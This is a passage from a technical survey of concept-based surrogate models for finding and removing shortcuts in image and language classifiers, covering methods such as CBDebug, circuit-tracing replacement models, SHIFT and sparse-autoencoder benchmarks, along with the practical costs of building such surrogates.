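Enouen and Galhotra also had GPT-3.5, an early chat model, mark the concepts in place of human annotators. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, hair colour was the class and gender the spurious concept. Worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On skin images with rulers, ink marks and other artefacts, the chance of ranking a malignant lesion above a benign one rose from 39.3% to 58.0%. The original model did worse than guessing on these images, and the retrained one was still far from useful for diagnosis.

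CBDebug treats a marked concept as spurious for every class. This suits backgrounds, but an engineer who wants to keep "water" as evidence for boats and remove it for birds would need to prune it class by class.

### Why removed concepts come back

Ordinary retraining often failed because the same shortcut still helped the model fit the training data. One post-hoc model on Waterbirds relied on "beach", "harbor" and "lake" for waterbirds, and on "forest" and "tree" for landbirds. After those concepts were removed and the model was retrained in the ordinary way, "water" and "bamboo" were among its top concepts. After CBDebug, the top five concepts for each class all described birds, although some, such as "orange wings" for waterbirds, aren't obvious features of the class.

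*Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) presents a faster method than retraining. The method estimates what the model's weights would have been if it had been trained without the concept. Because this approximates retraining on the same data, it probably has the same weakness as retraining.

Even without retraining, related concepts can also preserve a shortcut. In the table example, a dog with visible fur added 4 to the score before pruning. Pruning "dog" reduces this to 1, but rescaling doubles the weight of "fur" and raises it to 2. If the rule also combines concepts, the engineer has to remove those combinations too. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) describes a model with a weight for each pair of concepts, in which removing one concept also deletes every pair that includes it.

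Leakage is harder to find. If the value for "wood" is slightly higher when the picture contains a dog, the classifier can use that difference even after the engineer prunes both "dog" and "fur". In the shuffled-label test of *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, a model with yes-or-no concept values stayed at or near chance, so rounding the values can prevent much of this leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* instead penalises extra information during training, but increasing the penalty also gradually made the concept values less accurate.

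A residual can still detect the dog from the activations, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues use this to explain why pruning helped less when the model had one. But in their user study, the gain was almost the same with and without a residual (9.4 and 9.9 points), so a residual doesn't always undo an edit.

Even deleting part of a network may leave traces of the concept it stored. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) trains a network to store a chosen concept in a known part of its activations, which an engineer can later delete. The paper predicts that the concept will still leave a lasting and possibly detectable imprint on the remaining activations.

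### Removing a shortcut from the network itself

The post-hoc models in these experiments kept the underlying network frozen, so the edits changed only the classifier on top. Ghosh and colleagues used a surrogate to find a shortcut in an existing network and then changed the network. They put landbirds in front of forest and bamboo and waterbirds in front of oceans and lakes, and trained a ResNet-50 to tell the two kinds apart. It classified 96% of waterbirds on water correctly, but only 67% of those on land. Their procedure had three stages:

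1. **Detection.** They fitted their mixture of rule-based experts to the network. For a waterbird that the network had called a landbird, the rule included "forest".
2. **Elimination.** They inserted normalisation layers between the network's convolutional layers and fine-tuned it. These layers use regression to estimate how the background affects the activations, and remove that effect. This requires knowing the background of each training picture.
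3. **Verification.** They fitted new probes and new experts to the changed network. The probes for all the background concepts now fell below 70% accuracy, and the new rules contained no backgrounds. The new experts were right on 89–91% of waterbirds, whether on water or on land.

The new rules are weaker evidence than they seem, because they would exclude backgrounds even if the network still used them. Ghosh and colleagues let a concept into the rules only if its probe was at least 70% accurate, and the background probes had fallen below this threshold. A probe with 65% accuracy, for example, would still detect some information about the background.

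The network's own accuracy is better evidence. A companion paper, *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023), compared several ways to remove the shortcut.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| JTT (extra weight on pictures an earlier model got wrong) | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| GroupDRO (training to improve the worst group) | 91.8% | 90.6% |
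| Network with normalisation layers | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| Experts fitted to that network | 91.0% | 93.7% |

The changed network did almost as well on its worst group as on average, which would be hard to achieve if it still relied much on the background. The figures for the experts leave out the roughly 10% of pictures that the experts didn't cover, so they aren't directly comparable with the other figures.

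### Testing the original network

To check whether a correction has reached the network, an engineer has to run the network without the surrogate, before and after the correction. The most direct test measures the causal concept effect of the unwanted concept, for example with pairs of pictures that show the same duck on a lake and in a forest.

Suppose the original network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.95 on the lake and 0.60 in the forest, a background effect of 0.35. If the engineer prunes "lake" and "forest" from a surrogate, the surrogate's effect may fall to zero, but the network's effect stays at 0.35 because none of its weights have changed. If retraining has worked, the network might give 0.94 and 0.93, an effect of 0.01. The probabilities also need to stay high for waterbirds and low for landbirds, since a network that always output 0.5 would also have an effect of zero.

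A new probe can't replace this test, because the network may still represent the background without using it. The old surrogate describes the network before the correction, so refitting it to the new network's outputs is useful for finding what the network may rely on now.

The pairs should also include backgrounds that nobody marked as unwanted. A network that has stopped using lakes and forests may have started using sand or snow instead, as the retrained bird classifier started using "water" and "bamboo". Pairs with only the original backgrounds wouldn't reveal this.

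## Surrogates for language models

A language model predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a paragraph, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Nobody can list in advance the concepts a language model needs, because the same model may have to continue a recipe, a proof or a biography. Researchers therefore usually search the model's activations for recurring directions, called features, using methods such as sparse autoencoders, and label them afterwards. There can be millions of features, too many for a surrogate to combine in one readable rule, so researchers often explain one prediction at a time.

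### Building a replacement model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic built surrogates of this kind for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

These models keep a list of activations for each token, and each layer adds to the list in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. A block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs and kept the attention, in five steps:

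1. Train sparse features to imitate the MLPs. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and stays at zero unless its input passes a threshold. When active, it contributes to the predicted output of the MLP at that layer and at all later ones.
2. Run the model with the predicted outputs in place of the real ones. This is the replacement model.
3. To explain one prompt, run the original model on it and record how far each prediction is from the real MLP output. Add these differences to the replacement model as fixed error terms, and fix the attention patterns at their original values.
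4. Draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the features, the error terms and the prompt's tokens drive later features and the output.
5. Remove the parts of the graph with little influence on the output, and group similar features by hand.

If a_k stands for the feature activations at layer k, the predicted MLP output at layer l is

ŷ_l = D_1→l a_1 + D_2→l a_2 + … + D_l→l a_l,

where each D is a table of learned weights. Training minimises the squared distance between ŷ_l and the real output y_l, plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations from themselves, whereas these features predict an MLP's output from earlier activations, so they imitate a step of the calculation.

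The error term for a layer is e_l = y_l − ŷ_l. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that, on a fixed prompt, the error terms account for whatever the features miss. The replacement therefore matches the original exactly, but this is no evidence that the features are right. The same is true of a match achieved with the residual in a post-hoc bottleneck model.

Step 3 fixes the attention patterns so that a feature's total input is the sum of the effects on it. Another feature's effect is that feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. Suppose a "basketball" feature receives 1.6 from a "Michael Jordan" feature, 0.5 from a "sport" feature and 0.9 from error terms. Its total input is 3.0, and the graph can't explain the 30% that comes from error terms.

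For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model gave "basketball" a probability of 65%. The graph had two main paths, one from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general, and another from the player's name to features about basketball.

Even a short prompt can produce an attribution graph with millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues could usually remove about 90% of the nodes while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of nodes often remained. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes grouping features automatically, which reduces the manual work of interpreting the graph.

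### Agreement without error terms

The largest replacement for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and, without error terms, chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which left out the most predictable tokens. Small errors also build up, because each layer of the replacement receives slightly wrong activations from the layers before it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately, with a normalised error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

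Later work reports much higher agreement on narrower tests. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) studied models of four sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The replacement for the smallest chose the same token as the original model on 98.7% of prompts for the task under study. The paper found no circuit for extracting information in that model, and it takes the high agreement to rule out a poor replacement as the reason. This conclusion is too strong, because a surrogate can match a network's outputs while using a different mechanism.

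Another common measure is the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that the graph traces to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' features scored 0.61, compared with 0.37 for features that each imitate only one layer. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training features like theirs, reports scores of about 0.8 for two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

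However, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses this score only to measure how well features reproduce MLP outputs. To measure how well the replacement works as a whole, it compares the original and replacement models' top next-token predictions and their probabilities. The rationale is that a replacement should explain the behaviour on its own, and that changing the replacement should have the same effect as changing the original.

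### Changing features in the original model

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. They typically reversed the sign of a group of features, added the resulting change to the model's activations, and checked whether later features and the output changed as the graph predicted.

One test used Claude 3.5 Haiku and the prompt "calc: 36+59=". According to the graph, the model calculates the last digit and the approximate size of the sum along separate paths, then combines them. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The size was still about right, but the last digit matched 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

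They also ran a broader test on 20 prompts, switching off every feature in each graph in turn. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. In a stricter test, they made the same change in the original model and in the replacement with error terms. One layer later, the changes in activations pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

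Some of the agreement comes from the design of the tests. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct effects between features are almost certain to appear, because the test adds a feature's direction to the activations and the next feature depends on those activations through fixed weights. Indirect effects are the informative part of the test. In the case studies, the researchers also tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. To change the output, they often had to push a feature well below zero, which suggests that the features capture only part of each mechanism.

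### What the graphs leave out

Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can't explain why the model attended to a particular token. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active on the correct option, but didn't show how the model had identified that option as correct. An engineer would therefore learn very little from such a graph about why the model got a question like this wrong.

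Error terms can also hide important parts of a computation. When the model refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Unusual inputs like this one are often the ones an engineer most wants to understand.

Features may also be narrower than the concepts people have in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Switching off one feature may therefore leave much of a concept in place.

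### SHIFT: removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used features to correct a fault in a linear classifier. They trained the classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model, to tell from a biography whether a person was a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could do equally well by recognising gender instead.

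Their method, SHIFT, has five steps:

1. Use sparse autoencoders to split the language model's activations into features and error terms.
2. Estimate how much each feature helps the classifier. If m is the classifier's loss on a biography and a is the feature's activation, the effect is m(with a set to 0) − m(unchanged). Calculating this exactly would require a separate run for every feature, so the researchers estimated it from gradients.
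3. For each important feature, look at texts that activate it and at the tokens it makes more or less likely. Judge whether it is relevant to the person's profession.
4. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
5. If necessary, train the classifier further on the original data.

The researchers examined 67 features and judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. In the table, an answer "matches gender" if it is "professor" for a man or "nurse" for a woman. If a classifier ignored gender, its answers would match gender about 50% of the time.

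| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier using concept vectors | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 features chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
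| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT removed most of the reliance on gender. Choosing the 55 features by human judgement worked as well on average as choosing them using data in which gender and profession were independent. The researchers couldn't run SHIFT properly on individual neurons, because they could interpret almost none of them.

Further training on the biased data didn't bring the fault back, whereas the bird classifier started using "water" and "bamboo" after Enouen and Galhotra removed other background concepts. The 55 features may have covered nearly all the information about gender that the classifier could use. SHIFT changes the language model's own activations rather than those of a separate surrogate, but the autoencoders have to keep running alongside the model.

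The experiment shows that people can correct a classifier this way without any examples of male nurses or female professors. It is weaker evidence that they can find a fault they don't suspect. SHIFT doesn't require knowing the unwanted signal in advance, but Marks and colleagues had planted this one, so they knew gender was the problem when they judged the features.

A correction can also succeed when the explanation behind it is incomplete. In a separate experiment, Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M chooses between singular and plural verbs and limited the graph to 86 nodes so that people could label them all. When they replaced everything outside this graph with average values, only 21% of the model's preference for the right verb form remained. Larger graphs preserved more of this preference but took longer to read.

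### Automated tests of SHIFT

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger language model, judged the features in place of people. The score is

(accuracy after switching features off − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy).

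The result of Marks and colleagues before further training would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

The test also covered product reviews and Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. Again, switching features off made biased classifiers more accurate. One autoencoder was enough when it was of a newer type, whereas Marks and colleagues had used autoencoders throughout the model. The automatic judge agreed only moderately with human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. On this scale, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

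*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes a simpler version in a set of eight tests, run on more than 200 autoencoders. This version uses no judge and instead trains a probe to predict gender, then switches off the features that contribute most to the probe. It therefore tests whether the features keep gender separate from profession, but not whether someone could use them to discover that gender is the problem.

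Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, gave the best results on Gemma-2-2B. Most other types did worse as the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. This is probably because larger autoencoders split a concept such as gender into many narrow features, so switching off a fixed number of them removes less of the concept.

A later audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), casts doubt on these rankings. Chanin generated artificial activations from known features, trained 35 autoencoders on them, and built a perfect autoencoder from the same features. When the test switched off ten features, 11 of the 35 scored higher than the perfect autoencoder. When it switched off 500, better autoencoders tended to score worse (a rank correlation of −0.64 with one measure of true quality). On Gemma-2-2B, the score also fell during training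 for two of four autoencoders, even with ten features switched off.

Chanin recommends against using this test to compare autoencoders. The audit means that engineers can't rely on it to choose the best autoencoder for correcting a classifier. The audit doesn't undermine the original SHIFT result, which measured whether the corrected classifier identified professions more accurately.

### Simpler methods and objections

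Simpler methods often do as well as sparse features or better. Chanin summarises several such results:

- Kantamneni and colleagues found in 2025 that ordinary logistic regression on the activations detected concepts better than probes on autoencoder features, including when data were scarce, labels were noisy or the test data differed from the training data.
- Wu and colleagues, in a 2025 benchmark called *AxBench*, found that prompting a model changed its behaviour more effectively than adjusting autoencoder features. So did adding the average difference between activations with and without a concept.
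- Researchers at Google DeepMind reported similar disappointments on a safety-related detection task.
- Korznikov and colleagues found in 2026 that random features matched trained ones on several standard tests, including one that edits the model's behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues likewise acknowledge that baselines beat autoencoders on several SAEBench tasks.

Most of these comparisons start with a known concept. If an engineer already has examples labelled by gender, a linear probe takes less work than a search through features and is probably more accurate. In the professor and nurse experiment, training on balanced data reached 93.0% without any features, almost the same as SHIFT with further training. Features are most useful when nobody has such data or knows which concept to label. The classifier based on concept vectors is also a serious alternative. It reached 83.3% without sparse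 features, but someone has to choose its vocabulary beforehand.

Neurons are another baseline, since they require no extra training. Ameisen and colleagues set weak neuron activations to zero and found that their features did much better than the neurons on every measure they tried. However, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that many features of this general type are "neurons in disguise". If so, part of the expensive training only rediscovers neurons the model already had.

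In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) give three objections to debugging with features. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, the same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several different features can appear to cause the same behaviour. They cite a feature for refusing requests, found in chat data, that didn't carry over to ordinary web text. Similarly, a feature for gender found in biographies might not work on job applications. Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT only on biographies from the collection they had trained on, so they didn't check whether it works on other kinds of text.

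Lee and colleagues don't reject the approach altogether, and they describe a case where it worked. With Sieve, a set of autoencoders trained on programming data, strengthening features related to regular expressions (a notation for searching text) improved a model's results on problems that needed such expressions. Lee and colleagues demand that a claim about a feature predict what will happen on new inputs and be possible to disprove. For the gender features, that would mean predicting which job applications the classifier will judge differently once those features are turned off, and then running the classifier on those applications.

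## What a surrogate requires in practice

To build a surrogate, a team needs access to the network, a concept vocabulary, labelled examples, people who can judge the concepts, and computing time. How much of each it needs depends on what the surrogate is for.

| Use | Access | Labels | Human work | Check before trusting the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that the network uses concepts as intended | Activations for the probes; queries with changed inputs | Examples of every concept in the specification | Writing the specification; changing one concept at a time in test inputs | The network's output changes with the concept as the surrogate predicts |
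| Finding the concepts behind errors | Activations; gradients for a search like that of Abid and colleagues | Examples of each concept; correct answers for the errors | Looking through the errors and judging each suggested concept | The surrogate makes the same errors, and changing the suspected concept in the input corrects the network |
| Extracting knowledge | Activations | Examples of each concept; outcomes from a new source | An expert who can tell a finding from an artefact | Fidelity is high on new data, and the rule survives refitting and holds at the new source |
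| Correcting predictions | Activations; for activation edits, also the ability to change them | Examples of each concept; test cases with correct concept values and answers | Someone to supply correct values for each new input | Correcting some or all of the concepts reduces the network's error on the test cases |

A comparison of scores, such as Kumar and Ahuja's SURF, is an easy first test, but it can't replace the checks in the last column.

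### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes three main levels of access. With black-box access, a team can only send inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited access to the model's internals, which can include activations. White-box access covers the weights, activations and gradients, and allows fine-tuning.

A team that can only query the network can still fit q to its outputs, but people or another model must supply the concept values. As with SurroCBM, a good fit is then not evidence that the network represents the concepts. The team can also measure the effect of changing a concept in the input, as OCCAM does. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and Jackson, 2026) starts from a concept instead of a picture. A vision-language model finds pictures that show the concept and locates it in each one. The method then masks that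 region and records how much the network's output changes. Because it only needs to measure a change in output, it also works on networks that write captions or mark areas in satellite images. Masking has the same drawbacks as other deletion tests.

CME only requires reading activations. Activation edits require changing them, which a provider that shares activations may not allow. A provider can instead let outsiders run any procedure on the network without letting them copy its weights. The 2024 paper calls this "de facto white-box" access, and it would be enough for everything in the table.

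A team negotiating access should list these abilities explicitly, because labels for levels of access vary in meaning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to the logs, prompts and records of tool use but not to the model's internals, so an investigator with grey-box access in this sense couldn't fit a probe.

### How many concepts people can handle

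A vocabulary has to suit the people who will read it. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), using 125 crowdworkers and a network that recognises scenes such as bedrooms. Three groups marked which concepts were present in each of ten photographs, working from lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A weighted sum of the marked concepts gave each of four scenes a score, and participants guessed which scene the network had chosen. A fourth group saw ten example pictures for a scene instead of concepts.

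| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Network's answer predicted | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

Guessing would give 25% in the third column. For the concept groups, that column shows how often the highest-scoring scene matched the network's answer. The researchers used only photographs for which correct concept values lead to the network's answer, so anyone who recognised every concept would have reached 100%. Errors in recognising concepts eliminated almost all of the advantage that concepts had over example pictures.

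Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend no more than 32 concepts, because 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64. This limit mostly reflects how many concepts people will tolerate, since participants' ability to recognise them had already dropped by 15 percentage points between 8 and 32. Most participants knew little about machine learning, so an engineer debugging a network may tolerate a longer list.

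Some concepts are harder for a network to learn than the answer they are meant to explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured this with average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures with a given concept or scene above pictures without it. After they adjusted the scores as if all concepts and scenes were equally rare, the median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts that mattered most in its explanation scored lower: 39.9% for "toilet", 18.8% for "shower", 12.6% for "countertop", 11.1% for "bathtub" and 9.6% for "screen door". If a network is much worse at recognising bathtubs than bathrooms, it probably doesn't identify bathrooms by finding the bathtub.

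This evidence alone may not be enough to rule out such concepts, because several unreliable signs can add up to a reliable answer. The comparison also favoured the scenes, since the scene network had learned its task directly while the concept classifiers were linear models on another network's activations. Using activations from a network trained on scenes made no significant difference. Still, a concept can't contribute much to an explanation if its classifier usually gets it wrong.

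### Labelled examples

The choice of labelled pictures can change the explanation even when the network stays the same. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a surrogate to their scene network twice, once with human concept labels from ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and once with labels from Pascal (10,103 pictures). The table shows the concepts with the largest weights.

| Scene | Fitted on ADE20k | Fitted on Pascal |
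|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

One likely reason is that the collections differ in content. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. The concept vectors also differed. For the 32 concepts that occurred often enough to test, the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.078, which is nearly at right angles, although the probes worked reasonably well on both collections. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing pictures that resemble the network's training data. Schmalwasser and colleagues' classifier test can measure this resemblance without concept labels.

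Few collections have suitable labels, because the labelling work multiplies with the number of concepts. *Measuring What Matters* reviewed 123 papers and found that 72 used CUB. Labelling the 3,000 photographs that CME used, with 112 concepts each, takes 336,000 judgements. Participants who judged 32 concepts per photograph took about 1.4 seconds per concept and missed over 40% of the concepts that were present. At that pace, labelling the CME photographs would take 135 hours.

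Wrong training labels can greatly reduce a bottleneck model's accuracy. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) added random errors to the training labels of these models. On CUB, accuracy fell by 16.6% with 10% noise and by 51% with 30% noise, and wrong concept labels caused most of the loss. On the animal photographs, 30% noise reduced accuracy by only 9.4%. Schmalwasser and colleagues found almost no harm from 25% random noise, but they fitted linear probes to a fixed network. A bottleneck model also learns its internal representation from the wrong labels, which probably explains much of the difference.

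A smaller number of careful labels may therefore be a better use of annotation effort. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) trained some bottleneck models with concept labels and outlines of the relevant regions for only part of the training images. When at least 10% of the images were annotated, the paper's main score for concept quality stayed within 7.8 points of the score with full annotation.

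### People who are unsure or wrong

Most experiments on concept edits take the correct values from a dataset. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked people instead. Each of 89 crowdworkers described two bird photographs from CUB, covering 28 groups of concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. They picked the options they thought plausible and dragged a bar to show how likely each was, which produced 4,984 judgements. About half of the photographs were ones the models usually got wrong.

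Most participants' probabilities were reasonably accurate, partly because they correctly gave zero to many rare options, such as purple. But they tended to set small probabilities too low and large ones too high. For example, they seldom chose the unusual colour "buff", even when it was right. Collins and colleagues judged the answers against averages for each species, so some apparent errors may be accurate descriptions of birds that differ from their species' average.

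The researchers then entered the judgements into existing concept models. Some edits corrected wrong answers, but others changed right answers to wrong ones. Models trained only on definite yes-or-no labels performed poorly when given uncertain values. Training on graded labels helped, though too much uncertainty in training was harmful. The original CUB labels came with words such as "probably", and the benefit of edits based on these labels depended heavily on which number the researchers substituted for each word. A team that lets users express doubt should ask them for a number and include graded values when fitting q.

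*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested whether concepts help people make decisions. In one study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of support and chose items so that the model was right on 80% of them. The model used only six concepts, to keep the task manageable. The table shows how often people were right.

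| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Concepts didn't significantly improve overall accuracy over the model's answer alone in either study. They did help with emails the model had misclassified, where 68% of decisions were right with fixed concepts, compared with 55% with only the answer.

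About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raises the editing group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, an improvement over the answer alone that barely reached statistical significance. This may be because people who choose to edit are more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues note that the same exclusion made no difference for emails. They suggest that edits help when the decision is hard and the concepts are easy to see. People can see a striped chest, for example, but can disagree about whether an email creates "time pressure". Even on the sparrows, participants changed only 33% of the concepts the model had gotten wrong, and they also changed 5% of those it had gotten right.

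Experts don't necessarily gain more. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 doctors and trainees with dermatology expertise diagnosed ten skin images with the help of a model that was right on seven of them. Seven participants made 93 edits, only 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. Those who edited were right 78.6% of the time and the others 78.0%. The study was too small to detect a modest benefit, and it had no unaided group, so it can't show whether the model helped. In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with a model's advice. Seeing concepts improved their play, but editing them brought no significant further gain.

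### Computing time and simulated users

Fitting linear probes and a small q takes little compute. Sparse autoencoders and replacement models for language models need far more, and naming their features can too. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) reports that scoring 200 concepts with a language model cost about $1 per concept. Prices have changed since, but the total cost still grows with the number of features.

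Tests with people also cost money (about $800 for the 125 crowdworkers above). *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to test explanations of text classifiers. The language model receives a description of the task and an explanation of the classifier and, in some versions, texts with the classifier's answers. It then predicts the classifier's answers for new texts, without any explanation of those texts. Explanations that lead to more correct predictions rank higher.

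Poché and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the user to test 24,560 combinations of classifier, dataset, explanation method and other settings for about $7. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) ranked first, and sparse autoencoders tied for second with independent component analysis. Principal component analysis ranked below giving no explanation. NMF also ranked first in a smaller test with two Gemini models, and participants in a human study by Zhang and colleagues recognised its concepts best.

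Non-negative factorisation won by modest margins. Counting ties as half a win, it won 65% of its comparisons against no explanation, but only 53% against the classifier's raw activations. Explanations clearly helped only when the researchers replaced class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". With the real names, the language model could apparently do the task without an explanation. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that people might rank the methods differently, so simulated users are best used to narrow down the options before a study with real users.

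### Choosing and testing a vocabulary

A team can build its vocabulary in five steps:

1. Set aside data for a final test.
2. Start from the specification. List the concepts the network should use and the ones it shouldn't, such as the tree trunk behind a woodpecker.
3. Fit the probes, and drop or relabel any concept whose probe fails on new pictures.
4. If fidelity is low, measure completeness to see whether q or the vocabulary needs work. Look for missing concepts where the surrogate and the network disagree.
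5. Measure fidelity on the data from the first step.

A fixed list of concepts is rarely enough on its own, because it assumes that the network encodes those concepts. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) avoid this assumption in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* by discovering concepts in the network's activations. But a large set of discovered concepts is hard to read, so they have to select a subset.

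Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, select concepts one at a time from a sparse autoencoder. They compare a small "student" classifier with a "teacher" network and take the inputs where a weighted sum of the current concepts misses the teacher's output by the most. In those inputs, they look for regions that matter to the teacher but not to the student, and shortlist the concepts that are active there. Let c be a concept's values over all inputs and R the remaining differences from the teacher's output. For a single output, the concept's score is

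|c · R| / ‖c‖.

Suppose a surrogate's woodpecker score is 1 too low for the first two of four photographs and 1 too high for the other two, so the residuals are R = (1, 1, −1, −1). The candidate concept "tree trunk", present only in the first two photographs, scores 2/√2, or about 1.41, while "grass", present only in the first and third, scores 0. The method would add "tree trunk", refit the surrogate and repeat. It stops when no candidate scores high enough, when the surrogate is almost as accurate as the teacher, or when several rounds bring no improvement.

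On six image and two text datasets, the model in *AnyBottle* was about as accurate as its teacher and used roughly a tenth as many concepts as comparable methods. Only the selected concepts need names, so there is less naming work. The final classifier learns from true labels, so a team that wants a surrogate would need to fit that classifier to the teacher's outputs instead.

An automatic search can also suggest a concept that the input can't contain. When *Explain via Any Concept* (2024) looked for concepts missing from the description of the yellow-breasted chat, a bird, the suggestions included "melodious song", which a photograph can't show. The concept improved the match for some other reason, so its name would have misled readers of the explanation. A person has to look at the pictures where a new concept is strongest before accepting its name.

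The final test needs separate data because the search picks whatever reduces disagreement on the pictures it has. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes every explanation as a surrogate estimated from a finite sample, so some of an explanation's apparent success can be luck. Data from another source, such as a second hospital, makes the test stricter.

### When a surrogate is not worth building

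If a team is free to replace the network, it can train a concept bottleneck model instead. Doing so reduces accuracy less than it used to. The model in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* classified 81.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly before any edits. Leakage remains a risk, but the team doesn't have to show that a surrogate explains the original network. A surrogate makes more sense when the network is already in use and its owner can't easily replace it.

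Concept edits also have little value when the concepts are no easier to judge than the answer. If a radiologist has to study the whole x-ray to decide whether there is fluid in the lungs, they could make the diagnosis directly. *Measuring What Matters* defines the work a model saves as the share of cases it answers by itself minus the average share of concepts that people check. Suppose a model answers 20% of cases without help and 40% when people check 30% of the concepts. The work saved falls from 20% to 10%, so the team would save more work without the edits.

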